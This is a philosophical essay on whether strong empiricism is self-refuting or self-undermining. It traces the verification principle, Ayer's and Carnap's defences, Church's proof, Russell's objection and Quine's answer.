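# Is Strong Empiricism Self-Defeating? The Arguments, and the Weaker Versions Scientists Can Defend

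## What empiricism claims, and the ways a theory can defeat itself

Empiricism is a family of views that give experience a privileged place in what people can mean, know or have evidence for. Its traditional opponent is rationalism, whose defenders hold that reason can supply some knowledge of the world that observation cannot. Modern empiricism goes back to John Locke and David Hume in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but *small-e empiricism* (Norton, 2026) traces the tradition to a sect of physicians in antiquity. It reports that by the seventeenth century the name was so strongly associated with medical quackery that Locke and his successors did not apply it to themselves. The name's reputation later recovered, and in the early twentieth century many leading philosophers casually called themselves empiricists.

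Critics argue that the strongest versions of empiricism fail their own standard. One such version claims that experience is the only source of knowledge. Anyone who asserts this presumably claims to know it, and if the claim is true, they must have learned it from experience. Observation can show that people find out a great deal by looking, and that some other methods do badly, but it is much harder to see how it could show that no other source of knowledge exists. Whether the critics are right depends on the exact claim and on the kind of failure.

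### Experience and the a priori

In this debate, experience means what people learn about the world by observation, such as by looking into a bag and counting five apples. Most philosophers include more than the five senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* also lists introspection (noticing a pain in one's knee), memory, testimony and the sense of how one's body is positioned. The philosopher Albert Casullo objects that a list doesn't explain why its items belong on it, so it can't help us decide whether clairvoyance would count as experience if it existed. Norton extends the idea of experience to instruments. An earthquake shakes a seismograph and a resident by the same physical process, and the seismograph's trace is the better record.

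A belief is a priori if its justification does not come from experience. Standard examples are "all bachelors are unmarried" and "2 + 3 = 5". By contrast, we need experience to learn that some bachelors are unhappy. A priori beliefs can still be wrong. Many people have found it obvious on reflection that every event has a cause, but many physicists now think that some subatomic events have none. Experience can overturn a belief even if it did not supply the justification. The encyclopedia entry compares this to people who have both a sense of touch and a bat's sonar. A belief based on sonar alone would be independent of touch, but touch could still correct it.

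Two further terms describe a statement itself rather than anyone's grounds for believing it. A contingent statement is true or false depending on how the world is, as with "there are five apples in the bag". "All brothers are male" is necessary rather than contingent, since it could not have been false. An analytic statement is true by virtue of the meanings of its words. "Murder is wrong" is analytic because "murder" means "wrongful killing", and "wrongful killing is wrong" is a truth of logic. "No object can be red and green all over at the same time" seems just as certain, but no substitution of synonyms will turn it into a truth of logic.

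Many philosophers reject the view that whatever is a priori is also necessary and analytic, and that whatever comes from experience is contingent. For example, "Water is H₂O" is, on a widely held view, a necessary truth that chemists could discover only by experiment. The main dispute between rationalists and empiricists is over statements like the one about red and green, which rationalists think express a priori knowledge of what the world must be like.

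The self-defeat arguments don't depend on whether people are born with ideas. Historically the two questions were discussed together, and Locke devoted the first book of his *Essay* to attacking innate knowledge. But the arguments concern what justifies a belief, while where a belief or concept came from is a matter for psychology. A child has to learn the word "bachelor" from other people but then needs no further experience to see that bachelors are unmarried. Conversely, natural selection might give an animal an inborn expectation that is false. Locke's own position shows that the questions are separate. He denied innate ideas altogether but still held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004), that people know mathematics, morality and the existence of God by intuition and deduction.

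The last term is inductive support, which makes a conclusion more credible without guaranteeing it. If bread has always nourished me, it is reasonable to infer that this loaf will too, but the loaf could be bad. In a deduction, if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. In Norton's scientific example, patches of light and dark on an astronomical photograph support a claim about where a light source is in the sky. Many such claims, collected over time, then support the claim that the sources are illuminated masses moving under an inverse-square law of gravity. Both inferences go beyond their evidence and could be mistaken.

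### Hume's division

Much of the later argument depends on Hume's division, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, between relations of ideas and matters of fact. Relations of ideas include the truths of geometry and arithmetic, such as that three times five equals half of thirty. People can discover these by thinking alone, and they would hold even if nature contained no circles or triangles. Hume's test for a matter of fact is whether its opposite is possible. "The sun will not rise tomorrow" is intelligible and contains no contradiction, so nobody can prove it false by analysing it.

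From this he concluded that knowledge of causes and effects comes entirely from experience. Adam, newly created and with perfect powers of reasoning, could not have worked out from the look of water that it would drown him. Someone who had never seen one billiard ball strike another could imagine a hundred outcomes and would have no reason to expect the one that occurs rather than any other.

Hume then observed that past experience gives direct information only about the particular objects and period it covered. He could find no argument that would justify extending it to new cases, such as the next loaf of bread, though he added that only "a fool or madman" would reject experience as a guide to life. The claim that matters of fact can be known only through experience is different from the claim that experience gives no good reason to believe anything beyond itself. A person can accept the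 first and reject the second, as most scientists do in practice.

Hume's division can also be applied to his own claim that matters of fact can be known only through experience. If that claim is a relation of ideas, denying it should be a contradiction, but rationalists deny it and do not seem to be contradicting themselves. If it is a matter of fact, then by Hume's own account it needs support from experience.

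### Four strong theses

Philosophers have put the word "only" in several different places, and the results are different doctrines:

- Only statements that experience could verify, apart from those true by definition, have meaning (the logical positivists' verification principle).
- All knowledge comes from experience.
- Only experience is evidence.
- Experience teaches people nothing beyond its own content.

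Each of these theses counts as strong empiricism when its defender makes no exception for the thesis itself. The clearest statement of the thesis about evidence is in Bealer and Strawson's symposium *The Incoherence of Empiricism*. In the opening paper, George Bealer formulates it as the claim that a person's experiences or observations make up that person's prima facie evidence, meaning whatever counts in favour of a belief unless something outweighs it.

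The theses are more independent than they look. Someone can trace all knowledge to experience and still think we have very little of it, as Hume did about causation. Someone can also accept only experience as evidence and think that it supports conclusions about atoms and distant galaxies. The thesis about content rules out such conclusions. According to it, physicists who read a detector's output learn only about the output, and talk of the black holes that produced it is a useful device for connecting one reading with another. Norton gives the name "Big-E" empiricism to the combination of this thesis and the claim that only experience informs us about the world.

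### Three ways for a thesis to fail

People often call any awkward doctrine self-refuting, but the word covers failures of very different severity.

If "There are no truths" were true, there would be at least one truth, so the sentence would be false. Reasoning alone therefore shows that it cannot be true. Bartlett (1988), in *Hoisted by Their Own Petards*, includes a lighter case, the rule that all rules have exceptions. If it applies to itself, it must have an exception, which would be a rule without any. The term "self-refuting" is best reserved for theses that would be false if true and theses that would be meaningless if true. The usual objection to the verification principle is that it is self-refuting in this sense.

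"John knows nothing" is different, because it may well be true. Perhaps John is a day old. What cannot happen is that John knows it. Knowledge requires truth, so if John knew that he knew nothing, he would know nothing, and yet there would be one thing he knew. Brandon (1982), in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*, uses the example to explain a logical analysis of self-refutation that the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie published in 1964. A thesis is self-undermining when, like this one, it could be true but nobody could know or justify it if it were. Bartlett has a cosmic example in the physicist P. W. Bridgman's tongue-in-cheek suggestion that everything in the universe is shrinking at the same rate. Every ruler would shrink too, so no measurement could detect the change. (Bartlett's own verdict is harsher: without any fixed standard of size, he thinks, the suggestion undermines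 its own meaning.)

Critics most naturally bring the charge of self-defeat against the claim that all knowledge comes from experience. The parallel with John is imperfect, because the contradiction in his case follows from the meaning of "know", while the case against the empiricist needs a further premise, that no experience could support the claim. An empiricist may dispute that premise. Even if the critics are right about it, they have shown that nobody is justified in asserting the claim, which is a serious problem for empiricists who assert it, but not that the claim is false.

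Sometimes a claim conflicts with what someone must do to defend it. If I shout "I am not shouting", my shouting makes the words false, but I can avoid this by writing them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives two similar examples from the philosopher D. J. O'Connor, "I am not speaking now" and "I remember nothing at all". Writing does not help with "I believe nothing", since any sincere assertion, in any medium, commits its author to believing something. Still, the proposition may be true. Brandon remarks of a related case that it is certainly true now that Descartes is not thinking, though Descartes could never have coherently asserted it.

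Bealer accuses empiricists of a failure of this practical sort. To apply their principle, they must decide what counts as an observation, a theory or a simple explanation. He argues that they settle these questions by consulting intuitions, in which a proposition seems true, and necessarily true, on reflection alone. Yet their principle excludes intuitions from the evidence. He also argues that the principle undermines itself because it isn't justified by its own standard. Empiricists can answer the first objection by changing their practice, or by showing that they used intuitions only as a guide and never as evidence. Neither reply would justify the principle if it fails its own standard.

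### Three ways to weaken a thesis

The quickest way for empiricists to avoid the inconsistency is to say that all knowledge comes from experience except the knowledge that this is so. Bartlett reports Carl Kordig's objection to a similar move by philosophers who deny that science is objective but treat their own remarks about science as objective. Kordig argues that they avoid contradicting themselves but give their own remarks an arbitrary privilege. A good restriction therefore needs a reason that is independent of the need to avoid self-defeat.

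Naming a subject is a more principled way to narrow the scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rationalism and empiricism defines empiricism about a subject S as the claim that people have no source of knowledge about S, or of the concepts they use in thinking about S, other than experience. Someone can therefore be an empiricist about physics and a rationalist about arithmetic. Whether the restriction also keeps the thesis from defeating itself depends on S. Empiricism about geometry doesn't apply to itself, because a claim about how people gain knowledge is not a claim of geometry. Empiricism about the world does seem to apply to itself, because it looks like a contingent claim about human beings, who are part of the world.

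Another option is to drop the word "only". On Bealer's own position, moderate rationalism, both experiences and intuitions are prima facie evidence. An intuition could then support a principle about evidence, so the principle need not fail its own test. But almost every rationalist accepts that experience is evidence, so that claim no longer distinguishes empiricists from rationalists.

The remaining option is to stop treating empiricism as a thesis. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen describes it as a stance, meaning a cluster of attitudes and commitments. Bozzo (2016), in *On What Empiricism Cannot Be*, doubts van Fraassen's argument for this move but illustrates the idea with pacifism. On this account, people are pacifists if they dislike violence and are committed to ending it, whatever else they believe. A commitment is neither true nor false, so it cannot refute itself. A rule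 such as "wash your hands before surgery" may be wise or foolish, but it cannot refute itself either. Critics can still ask why anyone should adopt empiricism.

These changes are independent, and a philosopher may make one without the others.

| Version | Scope | Keeps "only"? | A thesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only experience is evidence | Everything | Yes | Yes |
| Hume on matters of fact | Matters of fact | Yes | Yes |
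| Norton on science | Contingent statements | Yes | Yes |
| Bealer's moderate rationalism | Everything | No, intuitions count too | Yes |
| Van Fraassen's stance | Varies with the attitudes | Not as a belief one must hold | No |
| A rule for scientific argument | Arguments within science | Yes | No |

### Why a scientist might care

Scientists insist that science must be empirical, so the claim that empiricism defeats itself can sound like a criticism of them. If it were incoherent to demand observational support, an astrologer who was asked for data could respond by asking what data justify that demand.

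But a working scientist doesn't need any of the four strong theses. Physicists rely on mathematics that they never test by experiment. From the output of LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves, they conclude that two black holes have merged, which goes far beyond the content of the reading. They can set a theological claim aside as untestable without calling it meaningless. They do insist that support for contingent claims about nature has to come from observation, and they can give reasons for this that have nothing to do with the limits of all knowledge. When a result from the CERN laboratory in 2011 seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, physicists could check it, as Norton points out, by retracing step by step the physical processes that had produced it, which nobody can do with a revelation.

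Scientists run into trouble when they tell philosophers that untestable claims are meaningless, or that only evidence from tests could ever count as a reason. These are strong theses, and a philosopher can fairly ask what experiment established them.

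## The verification principle and whether it passes its own test

The logical positivists were the philosophers, scientists and mathematicians of the Vienna Circle, who met around the philosopher Moritz Schlick in the 1920s and 1930s, and their allies abroad. Their verification principle ties factual meaning to experience. Carl Hempel, one of the allies, gave a careful version in *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning*, in which a sentence makes a cognitively meaningful assertion, and so can be true or false, only if it is analytic, self-contradictory or capable in principle of being tested by experience. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic. "There are five apples in the bag" is testable because someone could look.

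Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, points out that the Vienna Circle was concerned only with cognitive meaning, which is whatever makes a sentence true or false. The positivists allowed that metaphysical writing might have poetic merit or express an attitude to life. They also agreed that a sentence could have cognitive meaning even if nobody had tested it. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer, who popularised the Circle's views in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), used the example of mountains on the far side of the Moon. No rocket could then take anyone there to look, but Ayer knew what a traveller would have to see to settle the question. By contrast, he could think of no observation that would help to decide whether "the Absolute" takes part in evolution and progress.

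### What the principle was for

The positivists wanted to end metaphysics, by which they meant attempts to describe a reality beyond the reach of science or common sense. Earlier critics, such as Kant, had argued that the human mind cannot know about such things. As Ayer (1959) explains in *Logical Positivism*, the positivists were original in basing their case on what people can say rather than what they can know. If a metaphysical sentence states nothing, there is no need to refute it. They took the same approach to the old quarrel over whether the things we perceive exist outside our minds. Each side's view is consistent with every possible observation, so the positivists concluded that there was no real question to settle.

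Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Circle, took one of his examples from biology. Hans Driesch had found that a sea-urchin embryo could lose some of its cells and still develop into a whole animal. He concluded that no mechanism could explain this, and that a non-physical agent, which he called "entelechy", directs the growth of living things. Critics complained that nobody could observe entelechy, and Driesch replied that nobody can see magnetism either. But physicists can use the laws of magnetism to predict that a compass needle will turn when a magnet comes near it. Driesch had no laws about when entelechy acts or what it does, so believing in it did not help biologists predict anything. By the verification principle, the word therefore added no factual content to a description of the embryo. Driesch could have fixed this by proposing, for example, that entelechy stops working below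 a certain temperature. Biologists could then have tested the claim, and might well have found it false.

### Applying the principle to itself

According to the verification principle, a sentence that is neither analytic nor self-contradictory has factual meaning only if experience could bear on its truth. The principle itself is not an observation report, since nobody can see or hear that it is true.

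The verification principle could still be a hypothesis that observation supports. If it describes how people use the word "meaning", we can test it, but Ayer admits that it then appears to be false, because ordinary speakers do call metaphysical remarks meaningful. The positivists also had not surveyed anyone's usage. If the principle is about something other than usage, it is hard to think of an observation that would count for or against it.

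The remaining possibility is that the principle is analytic, in which case denying it should be a contradiction. But a theologian who says "God is outside time, and I mean something by that, though no observation bears on it" does not seem to contradict herself. So the principle seems to be neither analytic nor testable, and by its own standard it asserts nothing. This makes it self-refuting in the strict sense, because if it were true it would be meaningless, and a meaningless sentence cannot be true.

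The positivists knew about the problem. In 1934 Carnap imagined a critic telling them that they "cut off the branch on which" they sit. The Circle had met a similar difficulty in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, at the end of which Wittgenstein calls his own propositions senseless and compares them to a ladder that the reader should throw away after climbing it. Ayer calls this "a vain attempt to have it both ways", since someone who thinks the principle states nothing cannot also think that what it states is true. Schlick said the principle was a mere truism, too trivial to call a theory. Uebel thinks this left Schlick nearly as exposed as Wittgenstein.

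### Ayer's definition

Ayer avoided the self-refutation by treating the principle as a definition, which counts as analytic. In the second edition of *Language, Truth and Logic* (1946) he called it a definition of meaning that was "not supposed to be entirely arbitrary", and in 1959 he said that the Circle had in effect adopted it as a convention.

But a definition binds only people who accept it. If I define a book as something with an index, most novels are no longer books, but I have discovered nothing about novels and novelists have no reason to care. Ayer replied that his definition did describe something real, the conditions that people's empirically informative statements in fact satisfy. A theologian can agree with that but will reject his further step, that only such statements and a priori ones should count as true or false, which Ayer acknowledges is a prescription. The philosopher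 Hilary Putnam argued in 1965 that a definition faithful to the customary idea of meaning would not exclude metaphysics, ethics and theology, so the positivists needed one that departed from it.

By 1959 Ayer had conceded most of this. He asked why anyone should accept the prescription, and answered that it does not follow that metaphysical statements are neither true nor false "unless one makes it follow". He no longer claimed that metaphysicians utter nonsense, and defended only the much weaker position that it is a matter of judgement whether metaphysics differs from science sharply enough for the difference to be worth marking in this way. He thought that marking it stopped people regarding the metaphysician as "a sort of scientific overlord" who uncovers a deeper layer of facts, but also blinded them to the interest of metaphysical questions. For example, he thought that J. M. E. McTaggart's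 argument that time is unreal is invalid, but that working out how to answer it can teach us something about what we mean by past, present and future.

### Carnap's proposal

Carnap distinguished asserting something about a language from proposing one. "In the language of present-day physics, such and such holds" is an assertion, and it is true or false. "I propose to build the language of science so that such and such holds" is a proposal, which is neither true nor false but may suit a given purpose well or badly. Carnap (1937) applied this distinction to empiricism in the second part of *Testability and Meaning*. He preferred to present empiricism as a demand that the descriptive terms of the language of science have some connection with possible observations, rather than as an assertion that all knowledge is empirical. The mildest rule he considered was "Every synthetic sentence must be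 confirmable", where a synthetic sentence is one whose truth or falsity depends on more than the meanings of its words. He also advised philosophers to avoid the words "meaningful" and "meaningless" in such discussions.

The principle applies only to assertions, so a proposal cannot refute itself. Carnap could still give reasons for it, some logical, such as that a language has a certain feature, and some empirical, such as that scientists who use the language reach agreement more easily. He compared the choice to choosing an aeroplane engine. Engineers can argue for one engine over another without believing that there is a true engine.

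Carnap paired his proposal with the principle of tolerance, which says that people may build whatever form of language they like as long as they state its rules clearly. In 1981 Putnam argued that tolerance makes sense only if there is no fact about which language is correct, and that Carnap's only ground for denying such a fact was that nobody could verify it. If Putnam is right, Carnap's case for the verification principle is circular because it assumes the principle.

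Thomas Ricketts answered that Carnap did not have to deny that such a fact exists and could instead ask Putnam to explain what "the way things really are" means apart from any particular language. Uebel adds that people can adopt tolerance as a policy, for practical reasons, without first proving that it is the only rational one. Putnam replied that a Carnap who held no doctrines and only asked for clarification was not "the Carnap I knew and loved".

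I think Carnap's defenders are right that his position is consistent, since we can recommend a language without proving that no language is uniquely correct. But if Carnap also tells metaphysicians that their question about the correct language is a pseudo-question, Putnam's objection still applies, because that is an assertion and needs support.

Surovell (2013), in *Carnap's Response to the Charge that Verificationism is Self-Undermining*, defends Carnap in a slightly different way, by combining the definition with the proposal. On this reading, "meaningful" gets an analytic definition, which passes its own test, and the reason for adopting the definition is that it picks out the expressions that are useful to scientists. Someone might then ask whether the preference for useful expressions is itself a useful expression. Surovell answers that preferences need not apply to themselves. A preference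 for short contracts, for example, is not a contract, and nobody would complain that it is too long. Melogno (2014), in *Verificationism and Self-Refutation*, also concludes that the positivists had replies strong enough to meet the self-refutation charge. (The definition does depend on a workable notion of analytic truth, which W. V. Quine later attacked.)

Carnap's reply to someone who declines the proposal depends on what that person is trying to do. Driesch offered entelechy as an explanation in biology, so he already wanted what biologists want, including predictions that other people can check. Carnap could tell him that the word did nothing towards that goal, and Driesch would have had to answer. A theologian may not be trying to predict anything. Carnap could ask her how theologians settle their disagreements, which she might find awkward, but he could not say she was mistaken to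 refuse the language of science. Reading the principle as a proposal saves it from self-refutation by giving up the claim that made it famous, that metaphysics is nonsense whatever the metaphysician's aims.

### Church's proof

Even if the principle were exempt from its own test, the positivists would still have had to say exactly what it means for experience to "bear on" a sentence, and their attempts kept failing.

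Verificationists could not require every meaningful sentence to be conclusively provable by observation, because no finite number of observations proves a law such as "bodies expand when heated". They also could not require every such sentence to be conclusively refutable by observation, which is close to the test Karl Popper proposed for science. As the course handout *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004) explains, no finite number of observations refutes "There is at least one red swan". "Every question has an answer" fails both tests.

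Ayer therefore proposed a weaker test in 1936. A sentence would qualify if, together with some other premises, it entailed an observation statement that those premises did not entail by themselves. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that this lets in every sentence, because Ayer had put no limit on the other premises. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" and the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" together entail "This is red", which the premise alone does not.

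In 1946 Ayer restricted the premises that can be combined with a sentence to verify it. A sentence is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if, together with one or more observation statements, it entails another observation statement that they do not entail alone. A sentence is indirectly verifiable if, together with other premises, it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone. The other premises must all be analytic, directly verifiable or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable. A sentence that is not analytic is meaningful only if it is verifiable in one of these ways. This blocks Berlin's trick, because nobody has shown that his "if" sentence is verifiable.

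The logician Alonzo Church found a way round the restriction. Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a two-page review, started from three observation statements, O1, O2 and O3, none of which entails either of the others. Let S be any sentence at all, and form the compound sentence D:

D = (not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

The proof, which the blog post *What Hempel didn't say about Ayer and Church* (2009) sets out in five steps, goes like this:

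1. **D is directly verifiable.** Suppose that D and O1 are both true. O1 rules out "not-O1 and O2", so "O3 and not-S" must be true, and therefore O3 is true. O1 alone does not entail O3. So D, together with one observation statement, entails another that the first does not entail alone.
2. **D and S together entail O2.** S rules out "O3 and not-S", so "not-O1 and O2" must be true, and therefore O2 is true.
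3. **If D alone does not entail O2, S is indirectly verifiable.** By step 2, S together with D entails O2. D is a permitted premise, because it is directly verifiable, and in this case it does not entail O2 alone.
4. **If D alone does entail O2, not-S is directly verifiable.** An "or" sentence entails something only if each half does, so "O3 and not-S" entails O2. O3 alone does not entail O2. So not-S, together with the observation statement O3, entails a further observation statement.

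D either entails O2 or it does not, so either S or its negation passes Ayer's test. For example, let D be "Either the bell is silent and the lamp is lit, or the floor is wet and the Absolute is not lazy." If we hear the bell, we can infer from D that the floor is wet, so D is directly verifiable. D alone does not entail that the lamp is lit, but D together with "The Absolute is lazy" does, so "The Absolute is lazy" counts as verifiable.

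Church's proof implies that every sentence passes only if we also assume that a sentence is meaningful whenever its negation is. That assumption is hard to deny, since if either one is true, the other is false.

According to the self-refutation objection, the verification principle excludes too much, including itself, whereas Church showed that Ayer's precise version excludes almost nothing. By that version, the principle or its negation would count as verifiable, but this does not help a positivist, because the same holds for "The Absolute is lazy." Carnap's proposal also faces Church's problem, because anyone who recommends a restricted language has to specify the restriction.

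### What survives

Uebel thinks the search for a precise criterion is still open. He cites James Justus's 2014 revival of a criterion Carnap proposed in 1956, and a criterion Sebastian Lutz derived in 2017 from Carnap's later work. Both apply to constructed languages, whose designers choose the vocabulary, and this gives them an advantage over Ayer's criterion. Church's S has to be a sentence of the language, so a rule about vocabulary can exclude "the Absolute" before anyone uses it to build a D. The hard part is finding a rule that excludes "the Absolute" and "entelechy" but admits "electron", since nobody can directly observe electrons either. Even such a rule would not show that speakers of ordinary English talk nonsense when they discuss the Absolute.

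Other empiricists have dropped the principle. In *An Empiricist Theory of Knowledge* (2008), Aune defends a view that owes much to Carnap, one of Aune's teachers, but rejects verificationism and the traditional empiricist refusal to accept things that cannot possibly be observed. In the chapter *Small-e empiricism Defined and Defended* (2024), Norton excludes from science any proposition that experience cannot support, but he calls the view that such propositions are meaningless "extreme" and does not endorse it. On Norton's view, Driesch's claim about entelechy was meaningful, but biologists could leave it out because nothing they observed supported it.

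Norton's position also makes it easier to describe cases where people are wrong about the limits of observation. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever find out what the Sun is made of. A few decades later Norman Lockyer noticed a new line in the spectrum of sunlight, which turned out to come from helium, an element then unknown on Earth. A positivist can say that claims about the Sun's chemistry were testable in principle all along, but nobody in 1835 could have known that. For Norton, such claims were meaningful throughout, and they entered science when the evidence arrived.

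## Whether empiricism can be known to be true: Russell's objection and Quine's answer

An empiricist who gives up the verification principle can still hold that all knowledge comes from experience. That claim is meaningful by ordinary standards and may well be true, but the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940) that nobody could know it.

### Russell's argument

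Russell's own statement of the argument takes up only a few lines. With one premise that he leaves unstated, it runs as follows:

1. Empiricism, however its defenders formulate it, includes some general proposition about how knowledge depends on experience. Call this proposition E.
2. If E is true, people can know only what they can learn from experience.
3. Nobody can learn E from experience. (This is the unstated premise.)
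4. Therefore, if E is true, nobody can know E.

Russell calls empiricism "self-refuting" for this reason, but he allows that it may be true, so his charge is really that it is self-undermining, like "John knows nothing". He can allow this because he thinks a proposition is true when it corresponds to a fact, whether or not anyone experiences that fact. A logical positivist could not allow it, since the verification principle would make an untestable E meaningless.

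The argument depends mostly on step 3. In Russell's theory, knowledge of the world starts from "basic propositions". Each one arises from a perception, which is the only evidence for it, as when someone feels the heat of a stove and says "hot". Pincock (2020), in *Russell and Logical Empiricism*, points out that no basic proposition makes a general claim. E is general, since it covers all the knowledge that anyone has or could have. To learn it from experience, an empiricist would have to collect cases, such as a man who knows about a fire because he smelled smoke and a woman who knows about it because she heard the alarm, and then infer that all knowledge is like this. That inference needs a principle for reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones. Russell held that experience cannot supply such a principle, so his short argument relies on a longer one about inference.

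### Principles that experience cannot supply

Russell had been working on the longer argument since 1914, when he proposed that if something has held in a great many cases and has never failed, it will very probably hold in the next one. He argued that experience cannot establish this principle, because it is about cases nobody has yet experienced. At first he classed it as a principle of logic, but by 1919 he had come to think, partly through Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the truths of logic are tautologies. The principle is not a tautology, since the world could be arranged in a way that misled us, so it was left without an obvious source.

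In "The Limits of Empiricism", which he presented to the Aristotelian Society in April 1936, Russell argued that empiricists face a difficulty even before they generalise. In his example, as Pincock describes it, a woman sees a cat and says "There is a cat." She can know that the cat is there, that she has said so, and that she has said so because the cat is there. Without knowing the last of these, she cannot tell that her words report what she sees rather than coming out by coincidence. But an empiricist in Hume's tradition will say that she perceives the cat and hears the words without perceiving that one produces the other. Russell concluded that she goes further than an empiricist should in claiming to know this causal link. He proposed at the time that people can perceive a relation closely connected with causation, but he later abandoned this view.

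Russell gave his final account in *Human Knowledge* (1948), where he replaced the single principle of 1914 with five postulates about how the world is arranged. One is that, for any event, there is very often a similar event close by at a neighbouring moment, so we can treat a table as one lasting thing. Another is that events with the same structure around a centre usually all come from an event with that structure at the centre. People in many towns who hear the same speech on the radio can therefore infer that one speaker made it.

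None of the five postulates is a truth of logic, and Russell thought science could not get beyond bare observation without them. He began his account of how people know them with other animals, which are adapted to their surroundings. When one thing really is a sign of another, animals tend to expect the second after the first. Human rules of inference refine these habits, and they are valid if the world has the features the postulates describe. Pincock reads this as an early form of externalism, the view that facts a person is unaware of can justify that person's beliefs. Russell added that inferences made this way are "self-confirmatory".

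The philosopher A. C. Grayling objected that this shows only that the principles have worked so far, which is the kind of inductive argument that had worried Russell. Pincock replies that the principles are justified by the way the world is, and that past success serves to reassure us. This reading is disputable, because earlier in the same book Russell says that the reasons for any belief must lie in data alone. Pincock gives more weight to the later passage, citing Russell's request in the preface that readers do so wherever two passages conflict.

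An empiricist might borrow this account and say that a true belief in E counts as knowledge simply because the world is as E describes it. But that knowledge would not come from experience in Russell's sense, so anyone who had it would be a counterexample to E.

The argument about inference is more damaging to empiricism than the 1940 argument because it gives a reason to think E is false, provided that scientists know roughly what they think they know. An empiricist can keep E by denying that scientists know this much. Russell did not claim to refute this sort of scepticism, but called it "too short and simple to be interesting". He thought that nobody actually believes pure empiricism.

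### Two ways out

One way to escape Russell's argument is to limit E to matters of fact, as Hume did, and to hold that E itself is analytic, so that it needs no support from experience. Bozzo reports that van Fraassen thinks the empiricist thesis is clearly not a tautology and must therefore be factual. Bozzo doubts that only experience could then support it, since the philosopher Saul Kripke thought that people could know some contingent truths a priori. But the empiricist cannot use this reply, because E rules out a priori knowledge of factual truths, so this escape works only if E is analytic.

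To test whether E is analytic, suppose a woman correctly names a thousand playing cards lying face down in another room, although no signal from them reaches her eyes or ears. If E were analytic, saying that she knows what the cards are would be a contradiction, and it does not seem to be. The empiricist may answer that she must have an additional sense, so her knowledge does come from experience. But if any reliable way of finding things out counts as experience, a rationalist can accept E too, by counting rational insight as another sense. Norton limits his own empiricism to contingent truths and does not call it analytic. He defends it by appeal to the successes of science and the failures of other methods, which amounts to rejecting step 3.

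The other way out is to accept Russell's conclusion and say that E is true although nobody knows it. This is consistent, but it makes E useless in an argument. If an empiricist tells a rationalist that she cannot know by reflection that every event has a cause, because all knowledge comes from experience, she can ask whether he knows that. If he says no, he has given her no reason to change her mind. He might say instead that E is probable, but to show this he would have to generalize from the cases he has examined to all knowledge, and Russell's complaint was that experience alone does not justify that inference.

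### Quine on analytic truth

The American philosopher W. V. Quine rejected the view of evidence that makes step 3 look plausible, starting with the idea that every truth is either analytic or confirmed or disconfirmed by its own set of experiences. He held E to its own standard without accepting that nobody could know it.

Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) argues that nobody has explained what "analytic" means without assuming that we already understand it. We might say that "all bachelors are unmarried" is analytic because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" have the same meaning, but then we have to explain what sameness of meaning is. Two expressions can apply to the same things and still differ in meaning, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" do. We could add that every bachelor is necessarily an unmarried man, whereas a creature with a heart does not necessarily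 have a kidney. Quine replies that we understand this use of "necessarily" only if we already understand "analytic".

Carnap hoped to do better with artificial languages, whose rules can list the analytic statements. Quine objects that from such a list we learn which statements to call analytic, but not what calling them analytic means. Labeling the list "Semantical Rules" does not help, because that term needs just as much explanation. In a later version of the essay, he compares the search for a language's real rules to asking which points in Ohio are starting points.

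Quine agrees that truth depends on both language and fact. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, or if "killed" meant "begat". But he denies that anyone has shown how to divide each truth into a linguistic part and a factual part, and so to pick out the truths with no factual part. He calls the belief in a boundary between those truths and the rest "an unempirical dogma of empiricists", accusing empiricists of failing their own standard.

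Aune thinks these objections fail against Carnap's later position. He also complains that Quine's second dogma was out of date by 1951. The dogma was that each meaningful statement is equivalent to some construction out of terms for immediate experience, and Carnap had given it up in the mid-1930s. But Quine acknowledges this in his essay and argues that a weaker form of the belief survived, in which each statement has its own range of possible experiences that would make it more or less likely to be true. If that were right, we could fairly ask which experiences would do this for E, and it would be hard to name any.

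### Empiricism as a scientific finding

Quine illustrates the alternative in *Pursuit of Truth*. Mineralogists find an unfamiliar crystal, which they call litholite, and one of them guesses its chemical composition. From this guess and accepted chemistry, they work out that litholite should give off hydrogen sulfide when heated above 180°C. If they heat some and smell nothing, they know that at least one of their beliefs is false, but they cannot tell by logic alone whether the error is in the guess, the accepted chemistry, or in principle even the mathematics.

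Quine says that scientists then try to give up whatever will least disturb their other beliefs, unless a more drastic change would make the whole theory much simpler. They protect mathematics because every science uses it, and he thinks this policy explains why mathematics seems necessary. On this view, called holism, people test large groups of beliefs together against experience, so they do not need a separate source of knowledge for mathematics or for very general claims that no single observation could confirm.

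Quine puts empiricism among these claims. Its traditional slogan is that there is nothing in the mind that was not first in the senses. Quine calls it "a finding of natural science itself", though a fallible one, that information about the world reaches us only through impacts on our sensory receptors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he counts psychology, economics and history as science, and regards science as an extension of common sense.

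If empiricism is a finding, evidence could overturn it. Quine says that telepathy and clairvoyance are still scientific options, "however moribund", and that some extraordinary evidence could revive them. Experimenters could test the woman who names the hidden cards by turning the cards over and looking for hidden signals. If her answers kept proving right and they found no signals after many careful trials, they would have some reason to doubt that all information comes through the known senses. Quine accepts that scientists would then have to give up empiricism, but science would continue, and they would still test their theories by predicting what people will see and hear. He treats such prediction as part of what defines science, just as runs and outs define baseball.

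Quine can therefore deny step 3. Nobody can infer E from a single perception, but the same is true of almost everything in chemistry. Experience can support E together with the physics and physiology to which it belongs, so E doesn't have to be analytic. Although E is about knowledge, it is still open to scientific study, because human beings are part of nature and scientists can investigate how information reaches them. If E is true, it can also be well supported by its own standard.

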